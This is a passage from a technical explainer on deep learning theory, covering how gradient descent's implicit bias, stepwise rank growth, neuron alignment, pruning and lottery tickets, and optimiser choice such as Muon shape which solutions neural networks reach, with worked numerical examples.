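The formula also links the peak at the interpolation threshold to directions with a small but non-zero strength. The noise term approaches σ²/sᵢ, so it becomes largest in these directions. In the setting of Advani and colleagues, with very many weights, the smallest non-zero strength is about 0.09 when there are half as many examples as weights and 0.17 when there are twice as many. When there are equal numbers of examples and weights, the strengths come arbitrarily close to zero.

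Advani and colleagues apply the same argument to a network with a wide hidden layer whose incoming weights stay fixed. Once the layer has more neurons than there are training examples, extra neurons only add frozen directions, and the functions the network can learn from those examples become no more complex. These directions are frozen from the first step and would start to move if the data changed, so training did not remove this capacity, though a shrinking account might count it as removed.

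### Two layers learn one component at a time

So far each prediction has depended on a single layer of trained weights. In the smallest network with two layers, one input passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so the network multiplies its input by u = ab. Suppose the correct multiplier is s and the loss is ½(s − ab)². If the steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)

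db/dt = a(s − ab)

The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight. When both are close to zero, both barely move, however large the error is. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so a² and b² both equal u. The product rule then gives

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

A larger linear network can be treated as a collection of these small ones. Any linear map is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. The rank of the map is the number of components with nonzero singular values. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the small starting weights line up with the components, each component follows the equation above independently of the others.

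Suppose the correct map has two components, with strengths 4 and 1, and the network starts with both at 0.001. A component with final strength s reaches half that strength at time ln(s/0.001 − 1)/(2s), which is about 1.04 for the strong component and 3.45 for the weak one.

| Time | Strong component (target 4) | Weak component (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 1.708 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
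| 2 | 3.998 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.000 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 0.749 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 0.957 | 0.001 |

At t = 2 the network has almost finished learning the strong component and has barely begun to learn the weak one. Its map is nearly rank one, so a network with a single hidden neuron could compute almost the same function. The loss falls quickly, stays near 0.5 for a while, and then falls again. Complexity, measured by rank, increases in steps from zero to one to two.

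The second layer causes this order. In a one-layer model that starts at zero and has the same uncorrelated inputs, each component follows du/dt = s − u, so both reach half their final strength at t = 0.69.

The result supports the growth picture and extends it to networks with both layers trained, which Wang and colleagues' theory did not cover. But it gives no reason to expect training to stop at a low rank. If the weak component came from noise in the targets, the network would still fit it by t = 5.

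### Steps in other architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a general account of these steps. They measure simplicity by the number of units that an architecture needs to express a function. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a filter in a convolutional network or an attention head in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. (An attention head combines information from different positions in a text.)

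Their account begins with saddles, which are points where the loss has no slope in any direction but from which some routes still lead down, like the top of a mountain pass. The point where all weights are zero is one example. Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that for every point where a small network's training would stop, a larger network has a matching point with no slope. The simplest way to construct it is to copy the small network and give the extra units zero weights. If the larger network could reach a lower loss, this point is usually a saddle.

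They also prove that a large network can keep behaving like a small one. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero. In a linear network, neurons whose weights all lie along one line remain on one line. As long as any of these relationships holds, even approximately, the network has fewer effective units than actual ones.

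Complexity can rise one unit at a time only if something breaks these relationships one by one. Zhang, Saxe and Latham find two mechanisms that do this, and both depend on differences in speed.

When a linear network starts from small random weights, every hidden neuron grows fastest along the strongest component of the data, so the neurons soon all point in the same direction. The weights become low-rank, although no neuron is idle.

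When a unit's output depends on products of its own weights, as in a simplified attention head, differences in how fast units grow come from their starting weights. A toy version is dv/dt = v², where v is the unit's size. If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at t = 499, when the second has only reached about 0.002. One unit grows while the others stay near zero, so the weights become sparse. In the version of their paper published at a 2026 conference, Zhang, Saxe and Latham write that steps from the data produce low-rank weights, while steps from the initialisation produce sparse ones.

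Under the two mechanisms, learning should respond differently to changes in the network or the data, and in simulations it did. Adding neurons to a linear network hardly changed its loss curve. Adding heads to the simplified attention model shortened its plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together than the largest of a few. When all components had equal strength, the linear network learned them all at once after an initial plateau, but the attention model still learned in steps.

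Linear networks also learned in steps when they started with large weights of low rank plus a small disturbance, so a small start is not strictly necessary. The steps depended on the network starting close to a state with few effective units.

The analysis of speeds covers only two-layer networks, and parts of it rest on heuristic arguments instead of proofs. It also doesn't apply to every architecture. A network with tanh neurons, whose response flattens out for large inputs, develops rank-one weights early on, but those weights do not keep it on a simple path afterwards. For ReLU networks, the theory predicts that the number of kinks in the learned function grows. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero is biased towards low rank in the deeper layers.

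### Classification and the maximum margin

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes according to whether a weighted sum is positive or negative. It is usually trained on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the size of the weighted sum, taken as positive if its sign is correct and negative if not. This loss falls towards zero as m grows but never reaches it. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, gradient descent can therefore keep enlarging the weights forever, and there is no least-norm solution for it to settle at.

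The direction of the weights does converge, however. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues. From any starting point, gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin direction, which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example.

If the example with inputs 1 and 2 has a positive label instead of a target of 5, the starting point gradually loses its influence. Suppose the weights start again from (3, 0). The part (2.4, −1.2) stays frozen, but the part along (1, 2) now grows without limit, so the frozen part makes up less and less of the total. This happens extremely slowly because the growth is only logarithmic in time. The weights are about (4.1, 2.2) after 1,000 units of time and (5.5, 5.0) after a million. In the direction of maximum margin,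 w₂ is twice w₁, but w₂ would take more than 10¹²⁴ units of time to reach even 1.9 times w₁.

This result can still be useful in practice because good generalisation does not require the exact maximum margin. The margin improves much faster than the direction. In the example, it is at 82% of its maximum after 1,000 units of time and at 93% after a million. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that, long before the direction converges, the classifier has a large enough margin on enough of the examples to generalise well.

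Adding layers can change which solution gradient descent approaches, even though the network still computes a linear function. With fully connected layers, the overall map still approaches the maximum margin, and each weight matrix except the last also approaches rank one. In a diagonal network, where each input passes through its own chain of weights, gradient descent favours classifiers that use few inputs. For certain ReLU networks, theorists have proved only that the weights approach a direction that meets some necessary conditions for a maximum margin, and this direction may not have the largest margin even among nearby directions.

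### Filling in a matrix

Matrix factorisation is another way to study these preferences. The task is to fill in a table of numbers from a few known entries. The model represents the table as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, so training it is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network. Because the matrices are as large as the table, their product can equal any table, and only the training procedure determines how the missing entries are filled in.

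Different measures of simplicity can lead to different answers. Suppose a matrix has 1 and 2 in its top row, and 3 and an unknown x in its bottom row.

- The smallest sum of squares puts x at 0.
- The smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the component strengths, puts x at 1.
- The lowest rank puts x at 6, because the bottom row is then three times the top row.

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from a small start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and they proved it in a restricted case. Vardi reports that Li, Luo and Lyu later refuted the conjecture in general. They gave evidence that gradient descent from an infinitesimally small start is equivalent to Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which starts at rank one and increases the rank only while some error remains. In the table above, that procedure would set x to 6. The rank grows in steps, as before,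 but here this affects the end point because training stops as soon as a low-rank table fits the known entries.

Razin and Cohen raised a more basic objection, that perhaps no norm describes which solutions gradient descent reaches. They showed that in some matrix problems gradient descent can send an unknown entry towards infinity. A table with the unknown x and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row shows how. Its rank is two whatever x is, but it gets closer to rank one as x grows. At x = 0 both components have strength 1, at x = 10 the strengths are about 10.1 and 0.1, and at x = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01. Meanwhile the table's norm grows without limit, which would never happen if gradient descent were minimising a norm. Razin and Cohen suggested that it minimises something like rank instead.

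Rank doesn't fully explain which solution gradient descent selects in other networks. Vardi reports that even for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error, no meaningful function of the weights exactly describes the selected solution, although the norm of that solution is at most twice the smallest possible.

### Larger starting weights

All of these preferences for low rank depend on the size of the starting weights. If the components with strengths 4 and 1 both start at 0.1, the weak one has reached 22% of its target when the strong one is half learned, compared with 0.8% if both start at 0.001. In the simulations of Zhang, Saxe and Latham, larger random starting weights made the plateaus shorter. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but the steps were less distinct.

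The size of the initial parameters can also change where training ends. One model in Vardi's survey represents each weight as a difference of two squares, wⱼ = pⱼ² − qⱼ². Every p and q starts at the same value α, so the model begins with w₁ = w₂ = 0 for any α. We can train it on the original example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and solve the equations for different values of α.

| α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|
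| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A small initialization leads close to (0, 2.5), which uses only one input and has the smallest sum of absolute weights. A large initialization leads to (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Both models start as the same function, have the same representational capacity, and fit the example perfectly. Which solution is simpler depends on whether we measure simplicity by the number of inputs used or by the sum of squared weights.

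The difference arises because the weights in this model grow by multiplication. If they start near zero, they have to grow a lot, and the weights for the larger input grow so much faster that the model fits the data almost entirely with them. A small adjustment to all the weights is enough when they start large, and the model then behaves almost like one with a single layer. Theorists call this large-start case the kernel regime, and Vardi notes that it does not capture the learning of new features.

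In related diagonal networks, adding fresh random noise to the labels at each step leads SGD to sparse solutions even when the weights start large. Large steps can also lead to sparse solutions in some problems where small steps would lead to the solution with the least sum of squares.

### Muon learns the components together

Replacing gradient descent with another optimiser can remove the stepwise order. The optimiser Muon has become popular because it trains networks quickly, and the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 used it. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied how Muon affects simplicity bias.

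The update to each weight matrix has components, like those of a linear map, and Muon makes their strengths approximately equal before applying the update. In the network with two components, each layer's weight for a component then grows at a constant rate, so u grows as t² for both components. The weaker component, with target 1, reaches its target first, at t = 1, when the other has also grown to 1. The component with target 4 reaches its target at t = 2. Only the ratio of these times matters, since the time units differ from those of gradient descent.

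Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences on MNIST images of handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. The pixel is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training set but not elsewhere. They trained convolutional networks with SGD and with Muon, then tested the networks on ordinary digits without the pixel and on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different labels.

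The network trained with SGD relied on the shape of the digit for much longer than the one trained with Muon, which began to use the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more than on the digit. This is a counterexample to the earlier argument that simplicity bias makes SGD more vulnerable to spurious features. But learning the strongest feature first helps only if that feature is the one we want. When the pixel was bright enough, the result reversed. SGD learned the pixel first, and the network trained with Muon reached the higher peak accuracy on plain digits.

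In another experiment, a linear network had seven sources of input and seven destinations for output, with a shared layer in between. The task was the same for every pairing, but training included only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD gave correct outputs for the 35 pairings left out of training. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task requires, while the other network's shared layer had a much higher rank.

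The researchers also trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. Transformers trained with SGD could then count in jumps of −2 almost as well as in jumps of 2, but those trained with Muon could not. Presenting the training data in a helpful order did not fix this, but imposing an order in which the weights were learned helped.

The researchers designed these small tasks to have a shared structure, so the results do not show that Muon harms large language models. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train at that scale with plain SGD. But the experiments provide clean evidence for the selection picture. In the task with seven sources, the architecture and data were the same and both networks fitted the data perfectly, so the difference on new pairings must have come from which solution each optimiser reached.

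### Problems that implicit bias does not explain

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) constructs counterexamples to a general recipe that the examples so far might suggest, which is to find the measure of simplicity that training minimises and then show that solutions that are simple by that measure generalise. The counterexamples use convex losses, which have no poor local minima. A standard theorem already guarantees that SGD generalises on these problems if the slopes and weights are bounded, so the only question is whether a preference for simple solutions can explain why.

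Their first counterexample has two weights, and every point (x, 1) with x ≥ 0 is a perfect solution. Gradient descent starts at (0, 0), so the closest solution, (0, 1), is also the one with the least norm. But the loss is tilted, so gradient descent moves right as well as up. Once it is far enough to the right, it moves straight up, and with very small steps it stops at about (0.19, 1). The least-norm rule that held for w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 therefore does not hold for gradient descent in general, even when the loss is convex.

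No other fixed measure can replace it. If we remove the tilt and extend the line of solutions in both directions, gradient descent does go to (0, 1). Both (0, 1) and (0.19, 1) fit perfectly in both problems, so they would have to be equally simple under any measure that gradient descent always minimised. But under many common measures, including the sum of squares, some point between two equally simple ones is always simpler. That point would fit just as well, and gradient descent didn't end there. With a more elaborate construction, Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to almost any measure that does not depend on the problem.

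Dauber and colleagues also consider measures of simplicity that depend on the problem. They construct a problem with many weights in which the random order and choice of examples sends SGD to widely separated solutions with the same training loss. For any such measure, the set of solutions that fit at least as well as SGD's and are at least as simple is so varied that an arbitrary choice from it could overfit severely on some other convex problem. Knowing that SGD picked a solution from this set therefore does not guarantee that the solution generalises.

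This is a demanding standard. The paper acknowledges that every solution in the collection might generalise well on the problem at hand. It rules out only an explanation that uses the measure and nothing else about the problem. Its constructions are also artificial, and they give little evidence of how often such cases arise in practice.

The strongest of these results holds only when the number of weights grows in step with the number of examples. When examples far outnumber weights, keeping the weights within a fixed distance of zero guarantees generalisation, and Dauber and colleagues leave open whether a more specific preference also contributes.

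## Neurons and spare weights in wide networks

In a linear network that starts near zero, the hidden neurons soon all point in the same direction, so a wide layer computes no more than a narrow one could. Something similar can happen in ReLU networks, which may start with hundreds of different neurons and finish with many near-copies and many others too weak to matter. This is the best evidence that training shrinks capacity. Pinson explains these changes with three principles (alignment, unlocking and racing) for two-class classifiers with one hidden layer.

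### Alignment

A ReLU neuron's weights respond only to its active examples, which are those that make its weighted sum positive. Early in training, the network gives each class a probability of about one half, so it is about equally wrong on every example. Each neuron's outgoing weights then settle so that the neuron either raises the score of class 1 and lowers that of class 2 by the same amount, or does the reverse.

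A neuron's incoming weights turn towards a target direction. For a neuron that raises class 1, the target is the sum of its active inputs from class 1 minus the sum of its active inputs from class 2. If the active inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 2) in class 1 and (1, 0) in class 2, the target direction is (3, 3) − (1, 0) = (2, 3).

Neurons that start out pointing in similar directions are active on mostly the same examples, so they have similar targets. Pinson conjectures that as the neurons turn, their active examples overlap even more, until they share a single target. The experiments support this when the starting weights are small.

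We can merge neurons that point in the same direction without changing what the network computes. For example,

3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂) = 5·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

so one neuron can replace two.

*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) proves a version of early alignment, which Maennel and colleagues described in 2018 with less rigorous arguments. If the starting weights are small enough, nearly all the neurons either line up with a few directions set by the data or become inactive on every training example, while the weights are still too small to affect the output noticeably. The turning finishes first because a neuron turns at most 180 degrees but may have to grow by a factor of thousands before it noticeably affects the output. In most of the cases that theorists have solved completely, there are only one or two directions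 for neurons to line up with. The main theorem assumes that the function guiding the neurons' directions has no saddle points, which can fail on complex data.

### Unlocking and racing

A simple model shows how a neuron's direction affects its growth. Suppose the pull towards the target has a constant strength of 1, and the neuron's incoming weights have the same overall size r as its outgoing weight. If δ is the angle between the incoming weights and the target, gradient descent with very small steps gives

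dδ/dt = −sin δ

dr/dt = r cos δ

A neuron at right angles to its target turns quickly but doesn't grow. One that points away from the target shrinks at first. The table shows how three neurons change when they start at the same size but different angles.

| Time | Starts at 30°: angle, size | Starts at 90°: angle, size | Starts at 150°: angle, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30°, 1.0 | 90°, 1.0 | 150°, 1.0 |
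| 1 | 11°, 2.6 | 40°, 1.5 | 108°, 0.5 |
| 2 | 4°, 6.9 | 15°, 3.8 | 54°, 0.6 |
| 4 | 1°, 50.9 | 2°, 27.3 | 8°, 3.7 |

Pinson uses "unlocking" for the point at which a neuron is close enough to its target to start growing quickly. In the table, the third neuron unlocks last. By t = 4 it points in almost the same direction as the others, but it is 14 times smaller than the first. Its effect on the output depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, which is about 190 times smaller than the first neuron's.

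Once the large neurons have grown enough to reduce the error, the pull weakens on every neuron with the same target, because it depends on the remaining error. The late neurons therefore stay small. Pinson's formula treats the angles as roughly constant, so the ratio between two neurons' sizes grows exponentially while the loss is high. In the simple model, the late neurons also finish turning, so the ratio levels off. In both, a neuron's starting angle has a large effect on its final size.

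Neurons in a network can compete in several separate groups at once. In one of Pinson's experiments, the data formed four clusters at different distances from zero. The neurons split into four groups that aligned at different speeds, and the loss fell in four steps. More complex data should produce more groups with fewer neurons competing in each, so the differences in neuron size should be less extreme and the network should be harder to prune.

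### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Pinson tested these ideas on a two-class task built from CIFAR-10, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The images were grayscale, with 1,024 pixels each, and the network had 250 hidden neurons. Pinson trained it with SGD in three settings.

| Training images | Starting weights | Could Pinson merge neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Very small | Yes, from 250 to 150, with a 0.1% increase in loss |
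| 200 | Normal (standard deviation 0.01) | Not without affecting the loss |
| 2,000 | Normal (standard deviation 0.01) | Not without affecting the loss |

In the first setting, Pinson merged neurons whose weight vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, meaning their directions differed by less than about 3 degrees. Plots show that the angle between a neuron's starting weights and its target predicted its final norm "to a large degree". The angle after 500 steps, before the loss had fallen much, predicted it better. Early angles were still informative in the other two settings, but the growth was less clearly exponential.

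Pinson gives two reasons why early angles cannot predict exactly which neurons will win. Some groups of neurons race later than others, so at any one moment a slow group looks weak. Also, once the loss starts to fall, each neuron's active examples and target can change, which may let a neuron that started badly catch up.

Pinson describes the network in the third setting as having fewer parameters than samples and therefore expects gradient descent to reduce its capacity less. But 250 neurons with 1,024 inputs each have over 256,000 weights, far more than the 2,000 images. The comparison therefore shows the effect of more data, not of having too few weights.

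Even in the first setting, gradient descent left the network with more capacity than the task needed. It reduced the number of distinct neurons, but the merged network still had 150, far more than the minimum. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce any linear classifier, and with 1,024 inputs, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of 200 images, as long as no image is a weighted sum of the others. The merged network could therefore still represent a function that memorises random labels for the whole training set.

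### When alignment prevents a good fit

Boursier and Flammarion also found that alignment can do harm. They constructed a simple dataset that a network with small starting weights never fits, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time. Very wide networks can usually fit their training data perfectly because their neurons point in every direction, so some can always reduce the remaining error. On this dataset, early alignment destroys that variety, and training ends with the loss above its minimum.

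This example comes closer to the strong version of the shrinking picture than anything in Pinson's experiments, because the network loses an ability it had at the start. The architecture can still represent a perfect solution, but gradient descent can no longer reach it, so the network has lost trainability. The loss also harms performance on the task the network is learning, whereas in the shrinking picture training removes only what the task doesn't need. The example is artificial, though, and doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

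### How many directions can remain

Pinson's neurons aligned strongly only when they started small. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, proved that neurons can also collapse onto a limited number of directions without a small start, if training includes weight decay and noise. They call this effective width collapse. In their theorem, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends training with at most

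2P − 1

distinct neuron directions, where P is the number of ways in which a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. (A hyperplane is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and so on.) A direction here includes the neuron's bias as well as its incoming weights.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The network minimises squared error plus a weight decay penalty, which can have any positive strength.
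- Every step of SGD adds random Gaussian noise to the weights, and the result holds in the limit as this noise goes to zero.
- The width goes to infinity while the step size goes to zero, and training then continues indefinitely.
- The proof uses a smooth, bounded approximation to the ReLU.

In return, it needs very few assumptions about the data. Earlier proofs of this kind of collapse mostly required special datasets, such as ones whose inputs are all at right angles to each other.

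Weight decay favours merging neurons that have the same active examples. Suppose every training input has positive coordinates, and two neurons with outgoing weights of 1 compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). Their squared weights sum to 4. One neuron can produce the same total, x₁ + x₂, on all the training examples, and its squared weights sum to about 2.8 when its incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. Liang and colleagues prove that for any two of the remaining directions, at least one training example is active for one neuron but inactive, or exactly on the boundary, for the other.

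The bound is finite but can be very large. A line can split 10 points in a plane in 92 ways, if no three lie on a line and we count each split and its mirror image separately. The bound is then 183 directions, and for 100 points it is 19,803. For 200 images of 1,024 pixels each, a hyperplane can generally make every possible split, so the bound exceeds 10⁶⁰ and doesn't constrain a network of realistic size. The actual number of directions may be much smaller. In an experiment with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, Liang and colleagues found that the neurons lined up along a few directions.

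The collapse also appears to be reversible in this setting. Liang and colleagues build on a 2018 theorem by Mei and colleagues, which shows that noisy SGD with weight decay approaches the same solution from almost any reasonably spread-out starting weights. A trained network's weights should qualify as such a starting point as long as some noise remains. If we replaced the training data, further training would then lead to the solution for the new data, restoring any lost directions that solution needs. The theorem doesn't give an estimate of how long this would take.

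### Weights on irrelevant inputs

Individual weights can also shrink, for example when they multiply an input that is irrelevant to the answer. Whether they shrink all the way to zero depends on the training procedure. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, compared SGD on small batches with gradient descent on the full training set. Both learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, but SGD was much better at removing them in the first layer.

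Suppose an irrelevant input passes through a weight u and then a weight v, so its contribution to the output is uv times the input. The best value of uv is zero. Full-batch gradient descent with very small steps leaves u² − v² unchanged, so if the weights start at u = 1 and v = 0.5, they end at about u = 0.87 and v = 0. The input then no longer affects the output, but u has hardly shrunk, and it receives no further gradient because v is zero.

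With small batches and noisy labels, training never comes completely to rest. If g is the slope of the batch's loss with respect to uv, one step changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu. Multiplying out the squares shows that this step also multiplies u² − v² by

1 − η²g²

In full-batch descent, g goes to zero as the loss reaches its minimum, so the shrinking stops. In SGD, noise keeps g away from zero, and both weights gradually shrink towards zero. With η = 0.01 and an average g² of 1, the difference u² − v² halves in about 6,900 steps. A batch 100 times larger makes g² about 100 times smaller, so halving takes about 690,000 steps. The rate of shrinking is proportional to η²/b, where b is the batch size.

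Beneventano and colleagues proved their main results for linear networks, and the strongest ones only for diagonal networks, in which every input has its own chain of weights. In diagonal networks, full-batch descent switches off an irrelevant input at whichever layer of its chain started with the smallest weight. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the chance that the first layer starts with the smaller weight for all ten is below 1 in 1,000. Adding weight decay makes full-batch descent switch off the irrelevant inputs at the first layer as well.

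SGD's noise is not enough to remove spare weights in two cases. First, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are blank in every image, so the weights on them never receive a gradient. Without weight decay, these weights keep their starting values, like the frozen directions in a linear model. Second, each neuron in a ReLU network responds to a different subset of the examples, and an input that is irrelevant overall may be correlated with the remaining errors on that subset, so some weights on irrelevant inputs can grow. In experiments with ReLU networks, some neurons behaved as the linear theory predicts and others did not.

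*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. With a learning rate ten times higher, the gap was still 23.8 points, but adding weight decay of 0.01 at the higher learning rate cut it to 0.3 points.

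So a network could reach full training accuracy and still depend on its starting weights. But under a standard recipe, with a high learning rate, weight decay and augmented data, Das and colleagues found no gap. This limits what we can conclude from theories that require very small starting weights, since standard training may remove much of the starting weights' influence.

### Pruning and lottery tickets

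Engineers have used pruning, the deletion of surplus weights from a trained network, since the late 1980s. But if they took a pruned network and trained it again from new random weights, it usually did worse than the large network. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin found that the small network could do just as well if it started from the right weights. They found those weights with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

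1. Train the full network from random starting weights, and keep a copy of those starting weights.
2. Delete a fixed share of the weights, choosing the ones closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their original starting values.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 2.

Frankle and Carbin called the resulting small networks, together with their starting weights, winning tickets. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 with Conv-6, an architecture from the original paper with six convolutional layers. They deleted 20% of the remaining weights in each of 21 rounds, which left about 11% of the weights after ten rounds and less than 1% at the end. The tickets stayed accurate until very few weights were left, then got sharply worse. Networks with the same number of weights in random positions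 did worst.

Frankle and Carbin made two claims that people often confuse. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that, trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in no more steps. Many experiments support this. The lottery ticket conjecture is that large networks are easy to train because they contain more possible subnetworks, so they are more likely to contain a good one, which SGD finds and trains. Frankle and Carbin said they had not tested the conjecture.

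Martinelli and colleagues collected about 40 quotations from papers, lecture slides and websites that use the lottery ticket idea to explain why large networks succeed. Several treat evidence for the hypothesis as if it established the conjecture.

### Why the lottery is a misleading analogy

Martinelli and colleagues tested whether a "winning ticket", a set of starting weights that trains successfully on its own, still succeeds when the network has other neurons too. They trained student networks with four hidden neurons to imitate a teacher of the same size. Some students learned to imitate the teacher almost perfectly and others got stuck. They then took the starting weights of the successful students, added one neuron with random weights, and trained again. If a winning ticket were enough, every run should have succeeded, but only about 65% did. The extra neuron changes the error from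 the first step, which changes the gradients of the other four. For the larger network to succeed, the extra neuron also has to end up in a state where it does no harm.

They then tried to disrupt the winning tickets in Conv-6. They restored a random share of the deleted connections, set them to values that would point the ticket's first gradient as far as possible in the wrong direction, and then trained normally. Accuracy was lower than for the ticket alone at nearly all levels of pruning. But when they gave the restored connections ordinary random values, the tickets did at least as well as they did alone.

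So a winning ticket doesn't guarantee success, because the rest of the network can make it fail. The Conv-6 results suggest that random surrounding weights rarely do this in a larger network. The 65% figure comes from a tiny network in which one added neuron makes up a fifth of the hidden layer, so we shouldn't expect the same failure rate elsewhere.

The conjecture also implies that the success rate should rise very fast with width. A hidden layer of eight neurons contains 70 different groups of four. Suppose that a network with four neurons fails 90% of the time. If the 70 groups failed independently at that rate, the network with eight neurons would fail only 0.9⁷⁰ of the time, or about 0.06%. Martinelli and colleagues measured the failure rate at different widths in another teacher-student task, and it fell far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts. The groups aren't independent,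 because they share neurons and all affect the same error.

Less extreme versions of the lottery fit better. If we count only groups that share no neurons, there are two tickets, and the predicted failure rate in the example is 81%. If each neuron succeeds or fails independently and the network needs four successes, the predicted rate is about 24%. The measured rates lay between these versions' predictions. The second version is close to Pinson's account, in which single neurons compete instead of whole subnetworks. Martinelli and colleagues consider that account promising, but note that it redefines what a ticket is and assumes very small starting weights and a fixed set of active examples for each neuron.

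### Escaping from bad minima

Martinelli and colleagues prefer to explain the success of wide networks by the shape of the loss. A narrow network can get stuck at a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss, even though better solutions exist elsewhere. As in the account by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, widening the network usually turns such a point into a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari showed this in 2000 by replacing one neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights and divide its outgoing weight between them. At the saddle, making the two copies different lowers the loss. Martinelli and colleagues call such new directions escape dimensions.

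Martinelli and colleagues demonstrate this with a three-neuron student and a four-neuron teacher. The student gets stuck at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. They then split one of its neurons at the start of training, giving the copies identical incoming weights and very slightly different outgoing weights. The wider student follows almost the same path as before and slows down at about the same loss. Then the copies separate, and all four neurons converge to the teacher's weights.

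Further support comes from Şimşek and colleagues, who counted families of solutions and saddles. In the networks they studied, the families of perfect solutions outnumber the families of saddles inherited from narrower networks once the hidden layer is about 1.5 times as wide as the task requires. This count doesn't show how likely gradient descent is to reach a solution, and some saddles are so flat that training can stall there. Martinelli and colleagues tested this with a teacher that had 30 hidden neurons and classified MNIST digits, training 50 students at each of several widths. At small widths, most students got stuck at a relatively high loss, but more reached a low loss as the width increased.

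This explanation covers only how well networks fit their training data. It doesn't explain why the solutions work on new data.

### What pruning removes

The surplus weights remain after gradient descent finishes, and a separate procedure has to select and delete them. Iterative magnitude pruning keeps the deleted weights at zero, whereas in the unpruned network they were small and could have grown if the data had changed.

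The surplus weights may also have been useful earlier in training. Frankle and Carbin could reliably find a winning ticket only by training the large network first. Random subnetworks of the same size did worse in Conv-6, so the small architecture can represent a good solution but has trouble reaching one from most starting points. Extra neurons can make a good solution easier to reach and become unnecessary afterwards.

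The same applies to the near-copies in Pinson's experiment. In the experiment with the split neuron, a near-copy let the network improve past the point where the smaller one had stopped. So although we could delete Pinson's near-copies without harm, training has not necessarily removed that capacity. Unless two copies are exactly identical, they stay together only as long as a difference between them would not help the network fit the data. Pinson's merged neurons had a similarity of at least 0.999, which leaves room for small differences that further training could amplify. A neuron that is inactive on every example is harder to reuse because it receives no gradient, and such neurons can hinder later learning.

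## The order in which patterns are learned

Counting neurons after training doesn't show how a network arrived at its final function, so researchers have saved copies of networks at many points during training and measured which patterns each copy had learned. The results mostly show that networks learn simple patterns first, but each method uses a different definition of "simple".

### Slow waves before fast ones

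One way to break a function into simple and complicated parts is to write it as a sum of waves. Suppose a network has one input z, between 0 and 1, and has to learn

sin(2πz) + sin(10πz)

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that the training of very large networks separates into components that each have their own speed, and that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, slowly varying components are easier to learn. Suppose a network is learning the sum of a slow wave that completes one cycle and a fast wave that completes five, and the error in the fast wave shrinks 25 times more slowly. By the time the network has learned 95% of the slow wave, it has learned only 11% of the fast one, so its output is a smooth curve with slight ripples. Learning 95% of the fast wave takes 25 times as long.

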